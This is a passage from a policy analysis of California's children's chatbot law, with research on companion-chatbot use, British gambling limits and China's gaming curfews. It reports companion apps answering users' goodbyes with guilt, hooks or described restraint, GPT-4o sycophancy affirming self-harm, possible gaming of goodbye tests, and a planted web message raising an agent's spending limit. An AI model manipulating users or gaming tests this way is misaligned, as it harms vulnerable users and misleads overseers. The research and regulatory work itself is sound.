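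The statute sets no pass mark. An operator could also argue that the words "any evaluation" require it to report only the tests it chose to run. An earlier version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required operators to assess the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and data from actual use. Operators do not have to send their assessments to a regulator, whereas companies in China do. The regime is closest to self-declaration, though it does not require a formal declaration.

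### The independent audit

An outside auditor checks compliance. A chatbot already on the market needs its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, and one launched after that date needs an audit before release. Audits then follow every two years. A substantial modification also needs an audit before release if the operator's risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator does that assessment itself, so it has a reason to find no increase.

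Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. The exemption addresses a complaint by the American Innovators Network, an industry group, that the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately. But a small company can run a risky companion app, and the exemption probably covers many specialist products.

The auditor checks whether the operator has policies and controls for each duty and has followed them, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. No provision requires the auditor to hold trial conversations with the chatbot, so the audit report could list few problems for a product that is well documented but poorly designed.

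CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a companion law on who may conduct such audits. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may conduct them. They may not audit their own work, have a financial interest that would impair their independence, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead. The first audits are due the day registration becomes compulsory, so unregistered firms could carry out many of them in 2028.

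The full report stays largely private. The audited operator sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with trade secrets redacted, and must keep it confidential. Parents will see only a shorter summary, which the operator writes and posts on its website within 90 days.

### Example: adding memory to a chatbot

Suppose a company with a chatbot open to teenagers wants to add memory in autumn 2027. The chatbot would recall last week's conversations and bring them up without being asked. Before the update goes out, the company must take these steps:

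1. It decides whether the update is a substantial modification. Memory materially changes what the chatbot does, so it almost certainly is.
2. It assesses the four harms. For example, testers could play a 15-year-old who mentions self-harm on Monday and returns on Thursday, and check whether the chatbot revives the subject in a harmful way. They could also check whether a brother or sister using the same tablet can draw out what the child said.
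3. It reduces the risks it has found and records how, perhaps by keeping conversations about self-harm out of the memory while retaining what it needs for the child's safety.
4. It turns memory off by default for children under 16 and lets a linked parent change the setting. It may leave memory on for older teenagers only if its guardrails work.
5. It updates its public child safety policy if the existing description is no longer accurate.

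The company can then release the update without anyone's permission. If it planned the same update for 2030, had revenue above $500 million and found an increased risk to children, it would need an independent audit before releasing it. A new voice would require the same assessment, but none of the defaults covers voices, so the company would have to decide for itself what to do if, for example, younger children mistook a warm voice for a real person's.

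### Penalties, lawsuits and dates

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could in theory bring $500 million in penalties, whereas the largest fine under China's Measures is about $30,000. But Chinese officials can order a service to suspend operations, while California's Attorney General must ask a court for an injunction.

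Under SB 1119, children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can sue over breaches of the crisis protocol, the safeguards, the default settings, the AI notices or the conversation rules. They can recover actual damages and legal fees. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Another law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. Families cannot sue under SB 1119 over a missing risk assessment or audit, so enforcing the pre-release duties falls to prosecutors, who do not routinely receive the assessments.

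The duties start at different times:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The age rule starts, and SB 243's special duties to known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, conversation rules, crisis protocol for children, and limits on data and advertising start |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General's public complaints system and for operators' first test of their controls with children and parents |
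| 1 January 2029 | First audits fall due for large operators, and auditors must register |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

The first two dates appear to leave a six-month gap in 2027 when no California statute will require the three-hour reminder or its replacement, although SB 243 will still require the general disclosure and suicide protocol. The drafters may not have intended this gap.

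### Privacy and teenagers' access

An operator cannot identify children without also checking adults. An adult who wants to talk to a chatbot on a website may have to have a face scan or show identification, and could reasonably worry about a record linking their identity to intimate conversations. The operating-system signal reduces this problem because it gives the app only an age bracket. Protecting everyone would avoid the check, but adults would then face a child's time limits until the operator knew they were not children. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked the legislature to extend the bill to all users, which would have made most age checks unnecessary.

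Newsom's objection to AB 1064, that it would deprive teenagers of useful tools, applies less to SB 1119, which permits access. OpenAI stressed that point in its public statement supporting the law. But if a general chatbot meets the definition, the two-hour cap also applies to homework, and teenagers whose parents will not link an account cannot extend it. The law also gives operators an incentive to bar minors, because doing so lets them avoid the risk assessment and the audit. Character.AI, a companion service, announced a ban on under-18s in 2025 after several lawsuits, and other companies may do the same.

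Some of the bill's supporters wanted stricter limits. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. SB 1119 bans simulated romance but addresses simulated friendship mostly through rules on flattery, dependence and claims of a special relationship.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a company could argue that it protects a chatbot's replies. The committee's staff reject this argument. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI has no free-speech rights of its own. They also cite a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as a system's output moves further from a human choice. In a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old, a judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment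 defence and let the case proceed. The parties later settled, so the case produced no authoritative ruling.

Sunstein also accepts that restrictions on AI speech can violate people's rights. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his co-authors note that people who carefully craft a model's output to express their own views may have a claim. The time and notification limits look more likely to survive a court challenge than the bans on flattery or romantic language, because the limits apply regardless of what the chatbot says. If a court struck down the conversation rules, a severability clause would keep the other provisions in force.

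### Auditors without agreed criteria

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors. The comparison partly supports the Chamber's objection, because financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and no similar rules define excessive flattery. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

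California has about two years to supply the missing audit criteria. According to the Office of Senator McNerney, another new law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. Those organisations' methods could become the criteria, but SB 1119 does not require auditors to use them.

### Federal pre-emption and other states

Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a statement saying that complying with state AI laws can be deceptive. The proposal stems from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, opposes the proposal.

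The FTC's theory fits SB 1119 poorly. The one-hour limit does not make any answer less true, and the ban on claiming to be human makes answers more accurate. The rule against diagnosing a child's illness is more open to challenge because it could block a correct answer. But a policy statement cannot repeal a state law, so a court would still have to find a real conflict with federal law. Under its own terms, SB 1119 does not require any action that violates federal law, so a successful challenge might remove one duty and leave the others. The executive order also exempted child-safety laws from its proposal for Congress to pre-empt state laws.

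Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires operators to estimate users' ages and covers any publicly available conversational AI service. Many other states protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. New York's earlier law on suicide and self-harm safeguards defines a companion more narrowly, and its criteria include asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

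## Experiments on heavy chatbot use and on chatbots that discourage leaving

China's two-hour reminder and California's one-hour session limit are based on the assumption that long use of a chatbot can harm people. Bans on emotional pressure are based on the assumption that a chatbot's messages can keep people talking after they have decided to stop. Experiments show that such messages do delay people from leaving, at least for a minute or so. The evidence that long use itself causes harm is much weaker, and researchers have hardly tested whether reminders help.

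### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known trial of everyday chatbot use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and analysed 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or their own choice), then compared the groups on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

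The assigned voices and topics did not significantly affect these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The link with heavy use is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. Participants had to chat for five minutes and could then decide whether to continue. The extra use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking. A break-up in the second week could also have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. To find out whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign it, for example by capping half the participants at 20 minutes a day.

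Lonely people seem more likely to start using these products. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students using a GPT-3 chatbot were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students.

Surveying the same people over time gives slightly better evidence than surveying them once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the nearly two-thirds who did not return, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people drop out. Another factor, such as worsening depression, could also lead a person both to rely on a chatbot and to see friends less.

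In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 participants either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. According to the review, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the trial. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

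None of these trials tested the durations that legislators chose. Participants had to chat for only a few minutes a day, while California's limits start to apply after an hour. The trials also recruited adults, whereas California's limits protect children. A one-hour cap may be a sensible precaution, but these experiments don't show that it works better than a two-hour cap.

### Attachment to warm chatbots

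A chatbot's personality has clearer effects than its voice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 3,534 British adults. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make the same model warmer or colder in five steps. A warm version joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while a cold one behaved more like a tool. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

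At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to four points, but attachment grew. Participants with warm versions reported more sadness when the week's conversations ended, by six points on average, and this difference increased over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

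The warm versions neither measurably helped nor measurably harmed people's mental health or social life. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average effect. Because a minority could still do badly, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is a trend in someone's ratings over four weeks and is not a diagnosis.

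Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment. This weakens one argument for California's rule that turns memory off by default for younger children, though children may react differently and memory also raises privacy concerns. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and then fell, because participants found the warmest version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was not far below that peak. A ban on extreme displays of affection could therefore miss the designs that create the most attachment.

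Even a month of ordinary chatbot use can change whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The share willing to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share willing to do so with a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift towards AI occurred among people assigned to discuss personal topics or choose their own, but not among those assigned impersonal ones. The assignment was random, so the topics probably caused the difference. These are stated preferences, and the study did not record whether anyone called friends less often.

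Time spent is a poor measure of harm, as a commercial field experiment shows. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports that a more personal, relationship-oriented style raised the number of sessions on a chatbot platform by about 7% and total time by about 11%. People who had come to learn something spent nearly a fifth longer in their first session and produced about a fifth more files and goals. People who had come to socialise stayed about a tenth longer with little change in what they produced, but a time limit would treat both groups alike.

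### Chatbots that discourage leaving

Messages that discourage people from leaving are easier to study, because the moment of leaving is clear. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three sets of records. Farewells were more common in long conversations, so the users who talk most are also the most likely to say goodbye.

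The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some ignored the goodbye. In a few, the companion described physically holding the user back.

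| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. The farewells came from software playing users on real apps, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit cannot show that a company intended the replies. Other users may have written some of the popular characters tested on several apps, and a language model may have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction. The result for Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app, shows that a company can avoid such replies.

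De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. On average, participants stayed for 16 seconds after the neutral farewell, 42 seconds when the chatbot begged them not to go, and 98 seconds when it said there was one more thing it wanted to say. The paper's headline claim of a 14-fold increase in engagement is close to the rise in messages sent, from 0.23 to 3.6 per person, but time spent rose only about sixfold.

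Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led other participants to write back. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. Three-quarters of those who sent at least one more message repeated that they wanted to leave. A second experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

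This is good causal evidence that a chatbot can delay someone's exit, but the delay was short and the experiment did not measure whether it harmed anyone. The experiment also did not test regular users, who might learn to ignore these replies after seeing them many times, or might find it harder to resist a companion they had known for months. A ban on such replies doesn't need proof that they cause illness, because a person who has said goodbye has decided to leave, and the company has no good reason to work against that decision.

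Regulators could not rely on complaints to find the worst cases. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the replies. Begging and physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation, and readers recognised it as manipulative, but it did not make them more likely to say they would do either.

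A regulator could detect manipulative replies cheaply by sending each app several hundred goodbyes before release, and could set a maximum share of such replies. None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, which suggests a true rate below about 1.5%, so a 2% limit would be achievable. Testers would need to vary the wording and include longer conversations, because a developer could otherwise train its model to behave well only on the goodbyes it expects.

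### Do reminders help?

China and California require both break reminders and notices that the chatbot is an AI. The trials described above did not vary either one, so they provide only indirect evidence about reminders.

That indirect evidence suggests that notices telling users they are talking to an AI may do little to prevent attachment, since most users of companion apps already know this. Participants in the British trial knew that they were talking to an AI and still became attached to it. Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to a stranger or to an AI, and were told beforehand which it was. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

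Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that notices reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their concern that the notices could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else will listen may not be helped by a reminder that it isn't a person. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Stressing that the chatbot exists in a separate reality could feed such a wish.

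The two researchers think a notice is less likely to hurt someone in a less emotional exchange, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. China's rule requires an extra AI notice for users who show signs of dependence, and if the researchers are right, these users are the most likely to take it badly. But this is an argument rather than a trial result, and the pair want research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

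The argument does not apply to break reminders in the same way, since a message about the time need not mention what the chatbot is. Gambling regulators have more experience with forced breaks. For chatbots, an operator could easily run the missing experiment by randomly showing users a break reminder, an AI notice, a suggestion to contact a friend, or nothing. The experiment should measure distress as well as session length, because a message that ends a conversation by upsetting the user has not helped.

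### What a human trial before release could look like

Neither China nor California requires companies to test a chatbot before release in the kind of human trial that the Singapore Consensus recommends. The experiments above suggest what such a trial would need.

To test a much warmer personality for its companion, an operator would randomly assign volunteers to the new version, the current version or no companion. The third group would show whether either version is better or worse than none, which the MIT and OpenAI trial could not show.

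The British estimate of one extra case per 23 users fits a rise in the worrying pattern from about 21% of people to just over 25%. A trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. It should include lonely people and heavy users, because they matter most and a sample of the general public will include few of them. The first trial should be limited to adults. If the product is open to teenagers, a smaller trial of teenagers could follow, with parental consent and closer supervision.

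The operator must also plan for people who drop out. The MIT and OpenAI trial enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, whereas the British trial kept 91% of those who had at least one conversation. Losing many participants is a problem even in a large trial, because the people who leave may be the ones the product has upset.

Four weeks is a reasonable minimum length for a trial, and eight would be better. A one-day test of the British chatbots would have found that people liked the warm ones, but would not have detected the growing attachment. A follow-up survey a month after the trial could show whether people missed the companion or went back to seeing friends.

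The operator should name one or two main outcomes in advance, such as loneliness and emotional dependence, and measure them with established questionnaires. If it measures twenty things and chooses afterwards, it will probably find one that looks good. It should also record behaviour, including sleep, time with other people and how long users stay after saying goodbye. User satisfaction should not be a main outcome, because the most engaging version may also be the hardest to leave.

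**Stopping rule.** An independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to end the trial, for example if depression scores became clearly worse with the new version or the chatbot appeared to have contributed to a suicide attempt. The statistical threshold has to be strict, because weekly checks will otherwise eventually produce a false alarm. Individual participants need protection too. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. Someone in a crisis may not press a button, so staff should also contact participants whose answers deteriorate sharply.

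A large company could afford a trial like this. The British researchers paid £12 an hour, so paying 3,000 participants for ten hours each would cost £360,000, before staff and analysis. That is a lot for a start-up, and eight weeks is a long time for a developer that updates its model every month. A regulator could require full trials only for large services and for changes to personality, memory or voice, and accept simulated conversations for smaller updates.

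### Why a trial would miss rare crises

A regulator would learn almost nothing about suicide or psychosis from even a good trial of this size. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of the current version has a severe crisis during any eight weeks, and that the new version doubles this to 2 in 10,000. These rates are illustrative, not estimates.

With 1,500 people using the new version, the expected number of crises is 0.3, and the trial would have a 74% chance of recording none. Recording none would not be reassuring, because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 in 10,000, ten times the rate assumed here.

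The number of people needed in each group follows from a standard formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, n is about 235,000. The trial would need 470,000 people, or about 1.2 million if it lost participants as fast as the MIT and OpenAI trial did. But after release, on a service with 10 million users, the same doubling would mean 1,000 more crises every eight weeks.

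Simulated conversations can fill part of this gap. Testers can pose as a thousand users who hint at suicide and check every reply, without waiting for real crises. These tests show how the chatbot responds, but not how its replies would affect a person.

### Staged release

A staged release can include more people than a trial can. After the trial, the operator would give the new version to a random 2.5% of its 10 million users and keep an equally large random group on the old one. With 250,000 people each, the groups would be large enough to detect the doubling in the example. If the new version did no worse, the operator could extend it to a tenth of users and then to everyone. Without a random comparison group, the operator could not tell whether a rise in crises came from the new version or from the time of year.

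Counting the crises would be the hard part, because a user in serious trouble may stop writing and the operator may never learn why. The operator would need reports from families and doctors as well as its own records. People in a staged release have not volunteered for a trial, so the operator should tell them about the change and let them keep the old version.

Chatbots can also cause problems that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Public discussion can give early warning of such problems. Researchers who analysed a ChatGPT forum on Reddit found a sharp rise in posts about attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. An operator that watches for such signs also needs to be able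 to restore the previous version quickly, and a regulator could make that ability a condition of moving from one stage to the next.

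## Online gambling and video games: limits on speed, stakes and playing time

Great Britain already requires online gambling games to be tested before release and to have built-in limits. To offer online slots there, a company needs a licence from the Gambling Commission, the national regulator. It must follow the Commission's technical standards, including a minimum time per spin, and a testing strategy that determines who checks compliance. Since the Commission slowed the games and the government capped stakes, players have lost less per session, but total gambling has kept growing. China limits the hours that minors may play video games, but a very large study of those limits found no sign that heavy play fell.

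### What the test houses check

The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires an approved test house to examine new online casino games (including slots), bingo games and virtual event betting products before release. The test house, an independent laboratory on the Commission's list, agrees the scope of the work with the company. The company must send the Commission the report before releasing the game, but does not have to wait for approval. The Commission licenses companies but relies on third parties to assess individual games.

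The test house first checks the random number generator, the component that decides each result. The Gambling Commission expects the test house to read the source code, look for publicly known weaknesses and run statistical tests on the output. The test house then checks that the game pays out according to its rules. The main figure is the return to player, the share of stakes that the game pays back as winnings in the long run. A slot with a return of 95% keeps an average of £5 from every £100 that players stake.

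To check this figure, the test house verifies the mathematics, has software play the game many times and compares the actual return with the expected one. It triggers jackpots and other rare results artificially, because ordinary play might not produce them during the test. Someone also plays the game by hand, for perhaps an hour, to see whether the common prizes work.

A gambling company may test the interaction limits itself only if it follows the Gambling Commission's guidelines for developing and releasing software. Otherwise a test house must do it. The tests take place before release and cover the speed of play, the absence of autoplay, the customer's spending limits and the on-screen time reminders. The Commission divided testing between companies and test houses according to how easy it is to see whether a game complies and how much harm a failure could do. Anyone can time a spin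 with a stopwatch, but a player cannot tell from an evening's results whether a random number generator is slightly unfair.

### When a game changes

A software change is major if it may affect a game's fairness, and a test house must then retest the game before the company releases the update. In one of the Gambling Commission's examples, a developer rewrites the way a game assembles its symbols so that it runs faster. This change is major because different code now applies the rules, even though the rules stay the same. In another, the developer changes the colour of a character's hat because an image licence has expired, which is a minor change, so the company can rely on its own tests. An update to a shared platform can affect hundreds of games at once, so a representative sample of them, covering every type and generation, must be retested.

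Because a company might be tempted to call a major change minor, a test house checks a random sample of its updates every year to see whether the company classified them correctly. According to the Gambling Commission, the audit also covers the company's controls on software changes and its monitoring of live games. The company must report any problems found in the audit, even those it has already corrected. A similar random check would be useful in California, where chatbot operators also classify their own updates.

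After release, the company must compare each game's actual return with the advertised one. The Commission suggests doing this daily, using the last 30 days of play, and warns that an error found only in the mobile version may not show up in combined figures. The company must also investigate complaints about fairness. It must not simply tell a customer that the game passed its tests, because some errors get through testing.

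### The limits on speed, autoplay and stakes

Most of the limits are in the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), last updated in October 2025. These limits first applied to slots, and the Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* lists those that now apply to other casino games. The government introduced the stake caps through separate regulations, and the Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* gives their dates.

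| Limit | Rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of slots | At least 2.5 seconds from the start of one spin to the next | October 2021 |
| Speed of other casino games | At least 5 seconds, except for poker between players | 17 January 2025 |
| Autoplay | The player must start each game separately | October 2021 for slots, 17 January 2025 for other games |
| Stake on slots | No more than £5 per spin | 9 April 2025 |
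| Stake on slots, ages 18 to 24 | No more than £2 per spin | 21 May 2025 |

All of these can be hard limits, since ordinary software can refuse a spin that comes too early or costs too much. Together they also allow a regulator to calculate how much a player can lose:

expected loss per hour = (3,600 ÷ seconds per spin) × stake × (1 − return to player)

At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. A player staking £5 a spin would bet £7,200 in that hour and, with a return of 95%, lose £360 on average. A 20-year-old limited to £2 a spin would lose £144 on average. Few people play this fast for an hour, but an unlucky player would lose far more than the average. The caps still permit losses that many people could not afford.

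Other rules help players set their own limits. Companies must prompt customers to set a limit on deposits, spending or losses when they register or first pay in. A customer can lower the limit immediately, but can raise it only after waiting at least 24 hours and then confirming the request. Players can also choose to receive a "reality check", a message that shows how long they have been playing. They cannot stake money on a new game until they acknowledge it. In this respect, the check is firmer than the chatbot reminders in China and California. But the player decides how often the message appears and can resume play immediately after acknowledging it, so it does not force a break.

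The standards also restrict pressure to keep gambling. Slots may not offer "turbo" buttons that speed up the result, or play winning sounds when a player gets back no more than the stake. Operators may not let customers cancel a withdrawal request and gamble with the money instead. Products may not encourage people to continue after they indicate that they want to stop, for example by offering a free game to someone who is leaving. Companion chatbots do something similar when they respond to a goodbye by hinting that they have one more thing to say.

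### Sixteen slots that ran too fast

A company that breaks a technical standard breaches its licence and must report the breach. Stakelogic, which supplies games to other companies' gambling sites, reported that its slot game Tiger Temple 88 had run with only 1.97 seconds between spins, which would allow 27% more spins an hour than the standard permits. Stakelogic had corrected the fault before it told the regulator, according to the Gambling Commission's *Settlement for Stakelogic BV* (2026).

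The Commission investigated anyway, and Stakelogic retested every game it offered in Britain. Fifteen more were too fast, by 0.001 to 0.675 seconds, so at least one was faster than the game that started the inquiry. On 25 June 2026, the company agreed to pay £122,835, or about £7,700 per game (Gambling Commission, *Stakelogic BV to pay £122,835 for running slots too fast*, 2026). In October 2025, the Commission had fined the owner of betfred.com £240,000 for slots that hid players' net position or celebrated losses as wins (Gambling Commission, *£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited*, 2025).

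The Stakelogic case raises a problem for the Commission's division of labour. Companies may test game speed themselves because it is one of the easiest standards to measure, yet one supplier released 16 games that ran too fast. The duty to report worked, and the investigation found faults that the company had not reported, but a company that never timed its games would have had nothing to report.

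### What happened to gambling after the limits

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compares the six months before the October 2021 rules with the six months after, using records from a sample of large gambling companies and surveys with about 300 slots players in each round. The share of slots sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. The share of stakes above £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, so players do not seem to have made up for slower spins by betting more on each one. The share of accounts losing more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%.

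Over the same period, the number of sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month. As a result, the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%, even though their share fell. Total spins rose from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion. In the surveys, 42% of slots players said they spent more time on slots than they intended before the change, compared with 37% in March 2022, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players enjoyed slots as much as before, so the limits do not seem to have spoiled the game for people without a gambling problem.

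This evidence does not isolate the effect of the rules, because no comparison group kept playing under the old ones and several changes happened at once during the pandemic. Some companies had already slowed their games or capped stakes voluntarily, which would make the official rules look less effective than they were. The evaluation also reports that the Commission had detected no new games that broke the rules, but this is weak evidence of compliance because companies time their own games.

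The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the £5 stake cap took effect. Gross gambling yield from slots, which is roughly what players lose, rose 12% to £773 million, and spins rose 7% to 25.1 billion. Yield per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. But some companies had changed how they measure session length, which could explain part of the fall in long sessions.

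The totals, which do not depend on how companies measure sessions, imply that players' losses rose by about 5% per spin and 6% per active account after the caps took effect. The caps are unlikely to have caused this rise. More plausibly, losses did not fall because the caps affect few bets. In the months after the 2021 changes, only 3.3% of stakes were above £2, let alone £5. Gamblers who used to stake £20 a spin may be losing much less, but national totals cannot show this. The National Centre for Social Research is studying the caps using surveys, interviews and data from gambling companies. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, expected a report by the end of 2026.

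There is even less evidence on reminders. Since October 2021, slots have had to show how much time and money the player has spent in the session. The share of slots players who said they were aware of how long they played was 76% before the change and 77% in March 2022. The first figure was already high, so the display had little room to raise it, and the survey did not check whether players were right. The evaluation did not test reality checks or compulsory breaks, so it gives no reason to prefer a two-hour chatbot reminder to a three-hour one, or to expect much from either.

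### China's limits on minors' gaming time

China has gone much further than reminders by limiting how long minors can play. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for up to 90 minutes on an ordinary weekday and three hours on a public holiday, and could not play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. (TechSpot). *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined whether heavy play became less common after the rule started.

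The researchers used anonymised records from Unity, a US company that makes software for building games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion Chinese profiles, Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The data ran from August 2019 to January 2020, which included several weeks on each side of the change. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*.

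Heavy play did not fall. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play after the rule as before it (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). The interval is narrow because the dataset is very large. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as practically meaningful, so they do not conclude that the rule made heavy play more common.

This is good evidence against a large fall in heavy play overall, but weaker evidence about children. The records covered players in general, so adults, whom the rule did not restrict, could have masked a fall among minors. There were also more profiles than people in China, so some players must have had several, and someone who divided six hours between two profiles might not have counted as a heavy player. The rule might also have reduced ordinary play among children without affecting the study's main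 measure, because a child who cut back from three hours a day to 90 minutes was already below the threshold for heavy play.

In 2021 the government tightened the limits to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Zendle and colleagues also analysed this change and reached the same conclusion. The study cannot distinguish a limit that children evade from one that companies fail to enforce, so it does not show that every time limit would fail. It also does not show what happened to children's sleep, schoolwork or time with friends, which are the reasons for having a limit.

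California's two-hour daily cap on children's chatbot use will be easier to evaluate if operators can identify children's accounts and report their use before and after July 2027. But researchers would need to follow the same children across services, because the cap applies to each operator separately. Ideally, they would also compare these children with children in a state without a cap.

### Which limits would suit an AI agent

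An online slot game is much easier to regulate than an AI agent. Each spin has a minimum length, a stake and known odds, so a short formula gives the expected loss. A purchase made by an agent has a price, but nobody knows in advance how likely the agent is to choose badly. A conversation with an AI companion has no price or fixed length, and no test house could compare its effect on a lonely user with an advertised figure such as a slot's 95% return to players.

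Stake caps are the gambling limit that carries over best to agents, since a card issuer can block a payment just as an online slot game can reject a bet. A single national cap would make little sense for purchases that range from milk to flights, so the limits that gamblers set for themselves are a better model. The rule that customers can lower a limit at once but must wait a day to raise it would suit agents particularly well. If the user had to confirm any increase outside the agent, a message planted on a web page could not get the agent to raise its own limit just before paying. Agents also need a cap on total spending, because an agent with only a £100 cap per purchase could place fifty orders overnight.

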